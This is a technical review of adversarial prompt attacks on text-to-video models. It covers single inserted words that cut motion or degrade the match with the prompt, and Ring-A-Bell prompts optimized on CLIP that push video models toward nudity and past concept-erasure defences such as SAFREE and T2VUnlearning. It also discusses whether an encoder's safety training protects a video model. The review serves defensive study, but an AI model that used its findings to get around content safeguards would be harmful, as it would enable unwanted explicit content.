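One added word almost stopped the motion in ModelScope and Open-Sora. Comparing motion scores across models is risky, however, because their clips have different numbers of frames. Without any attack, HunyuanVideo scored 35 with 17 frames and 72 with 49. On HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, some attacks also lowered the score by making the moving object smaller or the background stiller, without stopping the action.

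To test whether the words reduced motion simply by replacing the scene, Li and colleagues also rewarded the search on ModelScope for keeping the content of the original video. Similarity to the original rose from 67.0 to 86.2 out of 100, while the drop in motion shrank only from 41.8 to 38.4 points. An attacker can therefore take most of the movement out of a clip and leave its subject largely intact. The image attacks replayed on AnimateDiff could not have shown this.

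### Real words do more damage than odd ones

The attack with misspelled words is the study's closest comparison of odd tokens with ordinary language. It takes the word it has already chosen, tries 16 random misspellings, and keeps the one whose video scores worst. Misspelling the word reduced the damage on every model, for example from 25.1 to 19.8 points on ModelScope. Trying more misspellings increased the damage there, from 16.8 points with 8 to 23.3 with 32, but it remained below that of the correctly spelled word.

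After misspelling, 79% of the damage remains for ModelScope, 71% for CogVideoX, 65% for Open-Sora and 74% for HunyuanVideo. These figures don't clearly test the hypothesis that language-model encoders are especially good at ignoring odd tokens. HunyuanVideo has such an encoder but not the lowest share, which seems to count against the hypothesis. However, an encoder that understands language well may recognize "microwava" as "microwave" and be just as distracted by it, while a weaker encoder may be distracted by the unfamiliar pieces themselves.

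Adding nouns worsened the match most, and adding nouns or verbs reduced motion most. This suggests that the added word works mainly by introducing something that competes with the user's scene. The user's own nouns and verbs matter for the same reason. Deleting the most influential word lowered ModelScope's score by 21.8 points, while deleting the first word lowered it by 2.4.

Li and colleagues also used ModelScope to compare lists of candidate words, including the vocabularies of the three kinds of encoder. After a spell-checker removed word fragments and nonsense, the results were as follows, from the shortest list to the longest.

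| Source of the words | Words left after the spell-check | Drop in match score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,641 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA (Llama 3 version) | 5,377 | 21.3 |
| T5 | 11,188 | 22.2 |
| BERT | 16,959 | 24.5 |
| CLIP | 18,557 | 23.1 |
| GloVe | 74,495 | 25.1 |
| Word2Vec | 80,313 | 23.4 |

Words from BERT, GloVe and Word2Vec worked slightly better against ModelScope than words from CLIP, the encoder it uses, so its own vocabulary does not seem to contain special weak points. The length of the word list seems to matter more than its source, although each search tried only 64 words from its list. Longer lists contain more rare and specific nouns, such as "murrelet" (a seabird), and these may be more disruptive than common words.

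The spell-check limits what this comparison can show about encoders. It removed the fragments that belong to one tokenizer and not to another, which are the tokens most likely to exploit a particular encoder. The comparison therefore covers only seven lists of ordinary words, all processed by the same CLIP encoder.

### The missing transfer test

Li and colleagues optimized every prompt for the model they tested it on, so their results show how vulnerable each model is to an attack made for it, but not whether a prompt made for CogVideoX also works on Open-Sora. The five-character suffixes would have little effect to transfer, since they barely work on the models they were made for. The added words are more likely to transfer, but the search scores them by the video, so they may depend on the denoiser as well as the encoder.

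The missing transfer test would take little extra computation. Finding the added words took 64 videos for each of 105 prompts on four models, or 26,880 videos. Running each finished prompt once on the other three models would take only 1,260 more. If sharing an encoder helps an attack transfer, words found on CogVideoX should do more damage to Open-Sora than to ModelScope or HunyuanVideo. But readable nouns may well work on all four models, so misspelled words or strings of word fragments would be a better test, if the search can find any that work.

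Even a positive result would apply only to attacks that degrade a video, such as adding a word that puts fish soup into a video of a squirrel. An attacker who wants particular content would learn little from such an attack.

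## Prompts optimized on CLIP, tried on T5 and language-model encoders

Research on concept erasure comes close to providing the missing transfer test. Researchers often test defences with Ring-A-Bell, an attack optimized on Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. Several groups have now run a prompt set of that name on video models that use T5, umT5 or a language model as the encoder. On unprotected models, a nudity detector flagged between 29% and 70% of the frames or clips. Readable words in the prompts may explain most of this apparently strong transfer, and the papers disagree about what the prompts contain.

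### What Ring-A-Bell optimizes

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) treats a concept as a direction in CLIP's embedding space. If adding snow to descriptions of many different scenes changes their embeddings in a similar way, the average change is a direction for snow. The target of this embedding-space attack is the embedding of an ordinary prompt, shifted in the concept's direction. Ring-A-Bell searches for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to that target, and the search runs only CLIP ViT-L/14.

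Having a target made a big difference on Stable Diffusion. Hsu and colleagues tested 95 prompts from I2P, the collection of risky prompts that Yoon and colleagues also used. Unmodified, 50 of them produced nudity, compared with 49 under a targeted version of the five-character attack and 89 under Ring-A-Bell. So a search confined to the encoder can work well, even though the five-character attack did poorly on video models. Ring-A-Bell could also change more of the prompt, because it replaces the whole text with 16 new tokens.

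Odd tokens may not have caused the 39 extra successes, because the search can pick any token, including a plain word for the concept, and seems to have often picked such words. Hsu and colleagues report that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Gen-2, a commercial image and video generator, blocked nearly all of the original prompts unless the researchers altered explicit words. They also made some clips with Gen-2 but show only screenshots. For still images, Gen-2 required an average of 33.5 adapted tokens per nudity prompt, about twice the length of the optimized string, so these successes depended heavily on later editing.

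### The prompts on unprotected video models

*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested Ring-A-Bell prompts on two sizes of CogVideoX and on HunyuanVideo. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) added Wan 2.2, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added Open-Sora 2.0. All four papers propose defences and report results for unprotected models as a baseline.

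These studies also used ordinary prompts. Ye and colleagues had a language model write detailed descriptions of nudity, 100 for CogVideoX and another 50 in HunyuanVideo's preferred format. Xie and colleagues reused this benchmark, as did Fan and colleagues. Liao and colleagues took sexual prompts from SafeSora, some of which only hint at nudity.

| Model | Text encoder | Study | Ring-A-Bell | Detailed prompts | SafeSora |
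|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | T5 | Ye and colleagues | 30.3% | 57.1% | – |
| CogVideoX-2B | T5 | Liao and colleagues | 32.7% | – | 20.3% |
| CogVideoX-2B | T5 | Xie and colleagues | 31.8% | 56.1% | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | T5 | Ye and colleagues | 42.5% | 61.8% | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | T5 | Liao and colleagues | 39.9% | – | 20.4% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | T5 | Fan and colleagues | 28.6% | 58.6% | – |
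| Wan 2.2 (5B) | umT5 | Xie and colleagues | 69.6% | 67.3% | – |
| HunyuanVideo | language model and CLIP | Ye and colleagues | 69.9% | 78.1% | – |
| HunyuanVideo | language model and CLIP | Liao and colleagues | 61.6% | – | 26.8% |

Liao and colleagues report the share of clips in which at least one of 17 frames was flagged, while the other three studies report the share of all frames that were flagged. Counting clips should give higher rates for the same videos, yet Liao and colleagues report a lower rate for HunyuanVideo than Ye and colleagues do. Their definition of nudity may be stricter, since they count only four kinds of exposed body part, while Ye and colleagues count any nudity-related label.

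The Open-Sora row in Fan and colleagues' table needs some caution. Its rates for two defences match, to the second decimal place, those Ye and colleagues had already published for CogVideoX-2B, so Fan and colleagues probably copied them instead of measuring them on Open-Sora. The rates without a defence differ from Ye and colleagues' and may be new.

These results don't group by encoder type. Wan's umT5 is closely related to T5, yet Wan's Ring-A-Bell rate is more than twice that of CogVideoX-2B and about the same as HunyuanVideo's. The two sizes of CogVideoX both use T5, but their rates differ by 7 to 12 points.

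Part of the variation comes from how readily each model generates nudity at all. Dividing the Ring-A-Bell rate by the rate for detailed prompts roughly corrects for this. The ratio is 0.5 to 0.6 for CogVideoX-2B and Open-Sora, 0.7 for CogVideoX-5B, 0.9 for HunyuanVideo and 1.0 for Wan. The gap between Wan and the T5 models shrinks but doesn't go away.

Whether Ring-A-Bell beats ordinary prompts depends on which prompts it is compared with. It produced nudity 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as SafeSora prompts did. But detailed descriptions did better than Ring-A-Bell on every model except Wan, where Ring-A-Bell was ahead by two points. Where Ring-A-Bell did worse than these descriptions, its results are poor evidence that the optimization still works with a different encoder.

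### The same prompts against defences

The evidence for transfer would be stronger if Ring-A-Bell got past defences that stop ordinary prompts. Liao and colleagues compared five defences. Negative prompting steers the denoiser away from a description of the unwanted content. SAFREE and VideoEraser edit the prompt's embedding, and VideoEraser also adjusts the denoising steps. T2VUnlearning and CleanVideo train small modules inside the denoiser. The rates below are the percentages of clips with nudity.

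| Defence | CogVideoX-2B: SafeSora | CogVideoX-2B: Ring-A-Bell | CogVideoX-5B: SafeSora | CogVideoX-5B: Ring-A-Bell | HunyuanVideo: SafeSora | HunyuanVideo: Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 32.7 | 20.4 | 39.9 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| Negative prompting | 22.7 | 29.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 | 24.6 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | 17.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 55.3 |
| VideoEraser | 10.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 34.7 |
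| T2VUnlearning | 7.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 17.8 | 37.3 |
| CleanVideo | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

Liao and colleagues write that training-free defences fail severely on Ring-A-Bell, with rates as high as 58.4%, while their own method keeps the rate between 3.5% and 7.9%. The 58.4% is for negative prompting on HunyuanVideo, where the rate was 61.6% with no defence. SAFREE and VideoEraser, which are also training-free, cut the rate by more than half on CogVideoX.

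On CogVideoX-2B, SAFREE, VideoEraser and T2VUnlearning all let through slightly less nudity from Ring-A-Bell prompts than from SafeSora prompts. The pattern was reversed on HunyuanVideo, where SAFREE lowered the nudity rate by 43% on SafeSora prompts but by only 10% on Ring-A-Bell prompts.

One possible reason is HunyuanVideo's CLIP vector, which probably comes from the same encoder that Ring-A-Bell was built on. If SAFREE edits only the language model's part of the embedding, the optimized CLIP vector still reaches the denoiser. This explanation is speculative, and Starodubcev and colleagues found that such vectors usually contribute little. Researchers could test it by replacing the CLIP vector with one from a neutral prompt.

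Ye and colleagues' own comparison used detailed prompts in place of SafeSora and counted frames instead of clips.

| Defence | CogVideoX-2B: detailed | CogVideoX-2B: Ring-A-Bell | CogVideoX-5B: detailed | CogVideoX-5B: Ring-A-Bell | HunyuanVideo: detailed | HunyuanVideo: Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 30.3 | 61.8 | 42.5 | 78.1 | 69.9 |
| Negative prompting | 36.0 | 11.8 | 46.4 | 14.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
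| SAFREE | 32.4 | 14.2 | 35.1 | 10.6 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.7 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 12.7 | 20.7 |

Negative prompting on CogVideoX-5B lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 42.5% to 14.9% in one of the two studies, but only from 39.9% to 39.7% in the other. The way of counting could explain some of this difference, because Liao and colleagues give a defence no credit for a clip if it misses even one frame. Both studies found the prompts much harder to stop on HunyuanVideo than on CogVideoX.

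For Wan 2.2, Xie and colleagues tested most defences only on ordinary prompts, so the 67.3% in their main results comes from ordinary prompts rather than an attack. Their own defence, CLEAR, is the only one they also tested on Ring-A-Bell. It edits one layer of the text encoder, using pairs of prompts with and without the concept to find what to remove. On Wan, CLEAR lowered the rate from 67.3% to 11.1% for ordinary prompts and from 69.6% to 25.6% for Ring-A-Bell. On CogVideoX-2B, the rate fell from 56.1% to 14.6% for ordinary prompts and from 31.8% to 22.2% for Ring-A-Bell.

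CLEAR, which edits the encoder, has a weaker effect on Ring-A-Bell prompts than on ordinary ones. This is the best evidence in these papers that the Ring-A-Bell prompts are more than plain requests, because the edit should have worked about as well on both if they named the concept in the same words. The Ring-A-Bell prompts could be expressing the concept through odd tokens or just through less direct language.

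### Optimized embedding or readable words?

The text of an optimized prompt can carry over to CogVideoX or Wan, but its CLIP embedding can't. T5 and umT5 split the text into different tokens and output vectors of 4,096 numbers each, compared with CLIP's 768, so the denoiser receives nothing like the embedding that the search targeted. The prompt can still work if both encoders associate its words or fragments with the intended concept, much as "uccoisegeljaros" suggests birds to people who know the languages its fragments come from.

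The simplest explanation for the transfer is that the prompts contain readable words. Commercial filters detected something explicit in nearly all of the original prompts, and an encoder trained on ordinary text would detect it too.

The later papers describe the prompts differently. Ye and colleagues call them short, stylized prompts for explicit artwork, Liao and colleagues describe euphemisms and metaphors without explicit keywords, and Xie and colleagues describe paraphrases. None of these descriptions sounds like a string of optimized tokens, and the absence of explicit keywords contradicts Hsu and colleagues' experience with filters.

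The prompt set may have changed between papers. Ye and colleagues took it from two earlier erasure studies, and Liao and colleagues cite one of those studies, rather than Hsu and colleagues, as their source. Some versions might contain the I2P prompts that Ring-A-Bell started from, which would better fit the description of stylized artwork. It is clearer which prompts Xu and colleagues tested on AnimateDiff, because theirs have the token lengths that Hsu and colleagues used.

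Whether the results support the trade-off hypothesis also depends on what the prompts contain, which anyone could check by reading them. The rate on HunyuanVideo is among the highest. The hypothesis predicts a high rate there if the prompts are euphemisms, but the lowest rate if they are strings of odd tokens.

### The missing control

The control for wording suggested for AnimateDiff would help here too, but researchers couldn't separate the user's words from the attacker's, because every token in a Ring-A-Bell string comes from the search. They would instead have to keep the tokens a person can read and remove or randomize the rest.

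Suppose an attacker optimizes strings on CLIP to produce clips of the Eiffel Tower, and the strings contain "iron" and "Paris" among many fragments. With made-up success rates, the results might look like this:

| Version of the string | Model with CLIP | Model with T5 |
|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 90% | 50% |
| Readable words, other tokens randomized | 50% | 48% |
| Gain from the optimized fragments | 40 points | 2 points |

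The full strings work half the time on the T5 model, but the fragments account for only two percentage points of that. The readable words "iron" and "Paris" account for the rest, though a paper would probably report the whole result as transfer. If the readable words had worked only 15% of the time on T5, the fragments would account for 35 points, and their effect would have transferred from CLIP.

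The results above include no such comparison. Hsu and colleagues made the closest one on Stable Diffusion, where the original I2P prompts worked 52.6% of the time and the optimized strings worked 93.7% of the time. But the two versions differ in their readable words, so a string that just names the concept more directly would show the same improvement. Running both versions on CogVideoX would at least show how much of the 41-point gain remains with a T5 encoder.

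Randomizing the other tokens may interfere with how the encoder processes the readable words and make them less effective, so the control also needs a version with those tokens deleted.

### Why word similarity is a poor guide in T5

Repeating the prompt search in T5's embedding space is different from using a finished prompt on a T5 model, and Fan and colleagues give a reason to expect the repeated search to work poorly. Erasure methods have to separate concepts related to the one they remove from concepts they should leave alone, and with CLIP they can do this by comparing embeddings. When Fan and colleagues compared "nude" with the more than 30,000 entries in T5's vocabulary, the closest matches were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They concluded that T5's embeddings describe sentences instead of words, and had GPT-4o choose the unrelated concepts.

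Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) did a similar test in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, a paper by an overlapping group. They computed Ring-A-Bell's concept direction from its 50 published prompt pairs and found the five words nearest to it in each encoder. In CLIP, all five were terms for nudity or partial undress, while in T5 they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". They argue that Ring-A-Bell can't be applied directly to Flux, an image model that uses T5. The CLIP result also helps explain the readable words, since a search that follows this direction will tend to find plain terms for the concept.

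The contrast between words and sentences is somewhat imprecise, because CLIP was also trained on whole captions. More likely, CLIP's cosine similarities are meaningful because its training adjusts them directly. T5's training never compares vectors by their cosine and only requires that the rest of the network can use them.

To illustrate the difference, suppose each word has two numbers. The first represents something irrelevant, such as how common the word is, and the second represents snow.

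| Word | Vector | Cosine with "snow" |
|---|---|---|
| snow | (10, 2) | 1.00 |
| blizzard | (4, 2) | 0.96 |
| ladder | (10, 0) | 0.98 |

"Ladder" has a higher cosine similarity to "snow" than "blizzard" does, because the large first number dominates. A denoiser that has learned to use only the second number would treat "snow" and "blizzard" as the same and "ladder" as unrelated to either.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly the situation in umT5. A linear classifier trained to detect nudity in the encoder's internal vectors was wrong about 4.5% of the time at the first layer and 0.5% at the last. They also subtracted the average difference between the vectors for prompts with and without the concept, which is essentially the kind of direction Ring-A-Bell uses. This lowered Wan's rate on ordinary prompts from 67.3% to 24.5% without changing the image-quality score. They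 didn't try subtracting a random vector of the same size, so some of the drop may be general damage. Still, the direction evidently carries information about the concept, even if a dictionary search in T5 can't find a word for it.

Distance from a target is therefore a less useful score for an attacker's prompt search in T5 than in CLIP. A finished prompt with readable words can still work on T5, because T5 can encode the meaning of synonyms without placing them close together.

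The results on Flux fit this, with some reservations. Fan and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell against nine erasure methods on Flux. Hsu and colleagues had tested three of those methods on Stable Diffusion.

| Erasure method | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 89.5% | 27.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 68.4% | 32.1% |
| ESD | 35.8% | 18.3% |

The attack worked much less often on Flux in all three cases. But Fan and colleagues don't report how often the prompts worked on unprotected Flux, so the difference may be because Flux produces less nudity in general. Flux also uses CLIP alongside T5, so these results don't isolate the effect of T5.

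An attacker who can run the target's denoiser can optimize prompts against the model itself instead of relying on similarity between embeddings. UnlearnDiffAtk, which does this, succeeded 69% to 98% of the time against the same nine methods on Flux, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded 11% to 36% of the time. On CogVideoX-2B, Liao and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk got past T2VUnlearning 27% of the time and CleanVideo 22% of the time, compared with 5.8% and 3.5% for Ring-A-Bell. However, the UnlearnDiffAtk test used prompts chosen because they produced a lot of nudity on the unprotected model.

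Optimizing a single prompt this way can take more than 20 minutes on Flux, according to Jiang and colleagues. They attribute this to the size of T5's embedding, which has up to 256 × 4,096 numbers, nearly 18 times as many as CLIP's. Flux's 12-billion-parameter denoiser probably also accounts for much of the time, since this kind of attack has to run it at every step.

T5 still responds to individual words, despite its odd word similarities. Fan and colleagues removed soccer from Flux's images by switching off the model's attention to the "soccer" token. Misspelling the word as "soccerrs" changed the tokens, so the block no longer applied and Flux drew soccer again.

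## A language model as encoder: HunyuanVideo

HunyuanVideo seems to fit the trade-off hypothesis better than the other models tested so far. Five odd characters lowered its match score by less than a point, yet Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity more often on HunyuanVideo than on either size of CogVideoX, which uses T5. An encoder that is good at language could explain both results. But HunyuanVideo also has a prompt rewriter, a second text encoder and a much larger denoiser, and any of these might be responsible.

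### From the user's prompt to the denoiser

Tencent first sends the prompt to Hunyuan-Large, a language model that rewrites it. According to *HunyuanVideo*, this model handles prompts in different languages, arranges them like the captions in the training data and replaces complicated terms with simpler ones. It then corrects the rewrite by comparing it with the original. Tencent also fine-tuned a copy of the model on good rewrites to speed this up. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo PromptRewrite* offers a Normal mode, meant to make the user's intent clearer, and a Master mode, which adds composition, lighting and camera movement but sometimes loses details of the request.

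HunyuanVideo's main text encoder is a multimodal language model, which processes both images and text. The public release uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with added image training, according to the *Diffusers documentation* for Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models. Tencent used other language models for other purposes, so results on the public weights may not apply to its own service.

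The encoder processes the prompt after a fixed instruction to describe a video's theme, the look and position of objects, the actions, the background and the camera work, but it never writes this description. The Diffusers page on *HunyuanVideo* shows that the pipeline discards the first 95 vectors, which belong to the instruction, and by default allows up to 256 tokens for the prompt. The instruction still affects the prompt's vectors because the encoder can use it when computing them. For example, the vector for "kite" may contain more about colour and movement than it would without the instruction.

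As in other language models of this type, Llama's vector for each token contains nothing about the tokens after it. To make up for this, Tencent added a token refiner, a module that lets each token's vector use information from all the others. Diffusers doesn't list the refiner as a separate component, so it is probably stored with the denoiser. If so, an attacker who runs only Llama is optimizing vectors that the refiner will change before the denoiser uses them. Two video models with the same Llama encoder could also have different refiners, so "sharing an encoder" is less clear-cut than it was for CLIP models.

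The second encoder, CLIP-Large, turns the whole prompt into one summary vector. The model adds this vector to the one that represents the current denoising step, and the sum adjusts all 60 blocks of the denoiser. The Llama vectors instead pass through the blocks alongside the video vectors. The two have separate weights in the first 20 blocks and form a single sequence in the other 40.

### Why Tencent preferred it to T5

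Tencent's developers give three reasons for using a language model as the encoder. Training on images has already brought its text vectors closer to visual content, so the denoiser has less to learn than with T5. The model is better than CLIP at detailed description and complex reasoning. It can also follow an instruction, which is supposed to make the vectors emphasize the important parts of the prompt.

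*HunyuanVideo* reports that multimodal language models did better than conventional encoders in every setting, but gives no scores. Wan's developers found no clear advantage for a multimodal language model over umT5. To decide how large HunyuanVideo should be, Tencent did train smaller models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, with T5-XXL as the text encoder. These models took in text through cross-attention, so comparing them with HunyuanVideo would not isolate the encoder's effect either.

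Tencent changed both encoders in the next version. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8.3-billion-parameter denoiser, a main encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, and a second encoder, Glyph-ByT5, which helps the model draw written text accurately. The report describes no CLIP text encoder, and Hugging Face lists only Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and ByT5 for this version. A prompt transferred from HunyuanVideo to HunyuanVideo 1.5 therefore passes through different encoders.

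### Which layer the embedding comes from

A language model has dozens of layers, and each produces its own vector for every token. Wang and colleagues compared image generators that differed only in their encoder, and their results show how much the choice of layer matters. The scores below are averages over all the test prompts. The third encoder, bge-Gemma2, is Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to produce embeddings.

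| Encoder | Last layer | Average of layers | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | – | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| bge-Gemma2 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.789 |

With only the last layer, every language model did worse than T5. Llama 3, the family that HunyuanVideo's public encoder comes from, scored 0.675. For Mistral, layer 15 of 33 gave 0.725, while the first layer gave 0.375. Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers represent basic features of the language and late ones specialize in predicting the next token. For example, after "a red", the last layer may contain more information about which nouns could follow than about the color.

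Averaging keeps information from all layers, but layers with large values can dominate the result. Suppose one layer gives a token the vector (1, 1, 3, 3) and another gives it (100, 300, 100, 300). The plain average is (50.5, 150.5, 51.5, 151.5), in which the first layer's pattern is barely visible. Normalising shifts and rescales each vector to a mean of 0 and the same spread, which gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The average of these is (−1, 0, 0, 1), which reflects both layers equally.

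T5 gained almost nothing from this. T5's encoder doesn't predict the next token, so its last layer has no reason to specialize in that.

*HunyuanVideo* doesn't specify which layer Tencent uses, and Wang and colleagues didn't test multimodal models or an instruction like Tencent's, so their scores don't show whether Tencent's choice was better than T5.

In their study, they also used prompt rewriting, training the generators on automatically expanded captions and having Gemma 2 lengthen the test prompts to match. The scores therefore measure how well each encoder handles long, tidy descriptions, which favours encoders without CLIP's 77-token limit. They did not test damaged prompts.

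Training a new set of such generators to attack would take a lot of compute. Each existing one took about a week on 32 A100 graphics cards, so all 27 took roughly 6,000 card-days.

### Rewriting and encoding in one step

HunyuanVideo uses one language model to rewrite the prompt and another to encode it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RISE-T2V*, combined the two jobs. They give LLaMA2-Chat 7B an instruction to enrich the prompt and let it write a longer version. The internal states it produces while writing then guide the video. If E gives the model's states, the process is:

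h_instruction, h_original, h_new = E(instruction + original prompt + new text)

c = A(h_new)

The Rephrasing Adapter is a small two-layer network that turns the language model's states into vectors the denoiser can use. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AnimateDiff. They first trained the adapter and a small set of weights added to the denoiser on 12 million images with text. They then froze the adapter and trained the added weights on a million videos.

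The states h_new differ from those the model would produce from the new text alone, because each new word's state can also depend on the instruction and the original prompt. When the researchers trained the adapter on states computed from the new text alone, the pictures could be blurred or have distorted colours.

A separate rewriter passes on only the text it writes, so an odd string in the prompt is lost if the rewriter leaves it out. In RISE-T2V, the string can still influence the states of the new words, even if none of them repeats it. Combining rewriting and encoding may therefore protect less against attacks than a separate rewriter does, although the new words may still have more influence than the string.

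Zhang and colleagues compared the systems on 800 ordinary prompts.

| System | Prompt given to it | Visual appeal | Smoothness | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | Short | 6.39 | 0.983 | 31.36 |
| AnimateDiff with a separate rewriter | Expanded | 6.54 | 0.981 | 32.69 |
| RISE-AnimateDiff | Short | 6.61 | 0.984 | 31.95 |

Combining the steps gave the most appealing videos, while the separate rewriter gave the best match. The extra training may explain part of RISE-AnimateDiff's gain.

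RISE-AnimateDiff has much the same image and motion layers as AnimateDiff but uses Llama 2 instead of CLIP. Running the same adversarial prompts on both would come closer to isolating the encoder's effect than comparing AnimateDiff with HunyuanVideo does. Prompt rewriting in RISE-AnimateDiff would still complicate the result, so the test should also include AnimateDiff with a separate rewriter.

### Did HunyuanVideo's rewriter run during the attacks?

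Li and colleagues say the rewriter neutralized their inserted words on HunyuanVideo, but their description of the experiment makes it doubtful that the rewriter was running.

They used the Diffusers version of HunyuanVideo. Its pipeline consists of the two text encoders with their tokenizers, the denoiser, the video decoder and a scheduler for the denoising steps. It doesn't include the rewriter, which Tencent publishes separately to run with the code for Hunyuan-Large.

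The hardware also suggests that Li and colleagues did not use the rewriter. They generated HunyuanVideo's clips on two RTX 3090 cards, which have 48 gigabytes of memory between them. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token, and at one byte per parameter these alone would not fit. They could have run the rewriter elsewhere, but they don't mention doing so. They would also have had to rewrite all 64 candidates for each prompt, because the rewriter can remove an inserted word only if it runs after the insertion.

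The reversal they wanted to explain is small. On HunyuanVideo, adding one word reduced motion less than substituting synonyms did (29.9 points against 35.5), while on the other three models it reduced motion more. But the synonyms changed HunyuanVideo's prompts unusually heavily. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.69, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for the other models. That larger change could explain the reversal without a rewriter.

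The results for misspelled words also weakly suggest that the rewriter was off. If it had been on, it would probably have corrected "microwava" to "microwave", and the damage should have stayed about the same. Instead, misspelling reduced the damage on HunyuanVideo by about a quarter, which is within the range for the other models.

Li and colleagues report no test that compares HunyuanVideo with the rewriter on and off. They varied the model's resolution, number of frames and denoising steps, and tested the attack's settings on ModelScope. A simple direct comparison would run the finished adversarial prompts again with the rewriter on. It would also need to run unattacked prompts with the rewriter on, since Master mode can lower the match score by itself.

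### The encoder or the denoiser?

If the rewriter was off, the encoder is the next possible explanation for the model's resistance to the five characters. That resistance may come less from understanding language than from reading text left to right. A suffix can't change Llama's vectors for the words before it, at least until the refiner and the denoiser mix them with the rest, whereas in T5 the same characters can change the vector of every word.

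ModelScope's text encoder, CLIP, also processes text in one direction, yet ModelScope lost more than HunyuanVideo. The direction of processing therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the models differed by only a few points.

Putting the five characters at the front of the prompt could separate the two explanations, because there they could change every later vector in Llama. If they did as little damage there as they do as a suffix, Llama's command of language would be the better explanation. If they did much more, the original result would mostly be due to the characters' position. Li and colleagues tested different positions only with real words and only on ModelScope, where a word did the most damage at the front.

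The denoiser is an equally plausible explanation. HunyuanVideo's denoiser has over 13 billion parameters, while all of ModelScope has 1.7 billion, and the two differ in training data and design. Guidance exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt, and Tencent trained the public version of HunyuanVideo to imitate this step in a single pass. The imitation may be less accurate for unusual embeddings, so it might amplify the effect of a few odd characters less than real guidance would. Nobody seems to have tested this.

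A larger denoiser might also explain the high Ring-A-Bell rates, because it can generate more kinds of content. HunyuanVideo produced nudity even more often from detailed ordinary prompts, which don't require interpreting hints.

### A safety-trained model that never answers

Developers usually train chat models to refuse certain requests, but this training may not protect a video model that uses a chat model as its encoder.

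Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse all questions about kites. To write an answer, the model turns its state h at the last position into a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token) = softmax(W·h)

The training raises the probability that an answer about kites begins with words like "I'm sorry". HunyuanVideo takes the encoder's internal states for the prompt and never uses its next-token probabilities to generate an answer, which is where a refusal would appear. Its template also ends with the user's message, before an answer would start.

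Safety training changes the model's weights, so it may still change the states. Whether this matters depends largely on the order of training. Suppose safety training adds the same vector r to the states of every prompt about kites, so that E′(p) = E(p) + r. If Tencent then trains the denoiser on videos of kites with these states, the denoiser learns to generate kites from E(p) + r, and the shift does not prevent the model from generating them.

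The encoder would protect against prompts about kites if it gave them the same states as prompts about something else. Ordinary refusal training is unlikely to cause this, because the model has to recognize a request about kites to refuse it. A lack of kites in the video data could also offer protection, but that protection would not come from the encoder.

*SafeText* (2025) shows that changing the text encoder can prevent harmful images when the denoiser doesn't adapt to the change. The method fine-tunes the text encoder of a finished image generator so that the embeddings of unsafe prompts change a lot and those of safe prompts hardly change. The denoiser, which was trained on the old embeddings, then produced harmless images for unsafe prompts, including those from jailbreak attacks. The fine-tuning changed the embeddings directly, unlike a chat model's safety training, which targets the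 model's answers.

HunyuanVideo often generates nudity from ordinary prompts, so any safety training left in its encoder was not enough to prevent this. The training may still have had some effect, but nobody has reported nudity rates for the same denoiser with an encoder that never had safety training. The added image training may also have weakened Llama's refusals.

Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning. With last-layer embeddings, the average score rose from 0.675 to 0.690, so the tuning did not make the embeddings less useful for ordinary prompts. A test of safety would have to repeat the comparison with a strongly safety-trained model and content it refuses to discuss.

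Safety training is more likely to have an effect in the rewriter than in the encoder, because the rewriter generates text. Hunyuan-Large could refuse to expand a prompt or leave out the objectionable part. However, *HunyuanVideo* doesn't list safety among the rewriter's functions, and fine-tuning on rewritten prompts might have made refusals less common.

RISE-T2V is unusual because its language model, LLaMA2-Chat, writes a new version of the prompt that nobody needs to see. An adapter uses the model's hidden states from that rewrite. If LLaMA2-Chat refused a request, the adapter would receive the states from the refusal instead. Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter on states from successful rewrites, so the resulting video is hard to predict.

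### The path through CLIP

By default, Diffusers sends the same prompt to both of HunyuanVideo's encoders. A prompt optimized on CLIP could therefore work through the CLIP vector, as suggested earlier for Ring-A-Bell, even if Llama can't interpret its odd tokens.

However, HunyuanVideo's denoiser receives only one CLIP vector, whereas Stable Diffusion's receives all 77. A single vector can suggest a general subject but is poorly suited to conveying details. Wang and colleagues added a summary vector in the same way to two of their generators, and the average score stayed at 0.737 for one and fell from 0.710 to 0.698 for the other. Their summary vectors came from the main encoder, so they may have repeated information the denoiser already had. A CLIP vector could add different information, especially when the two encoders represent a prompt's meaning differently.

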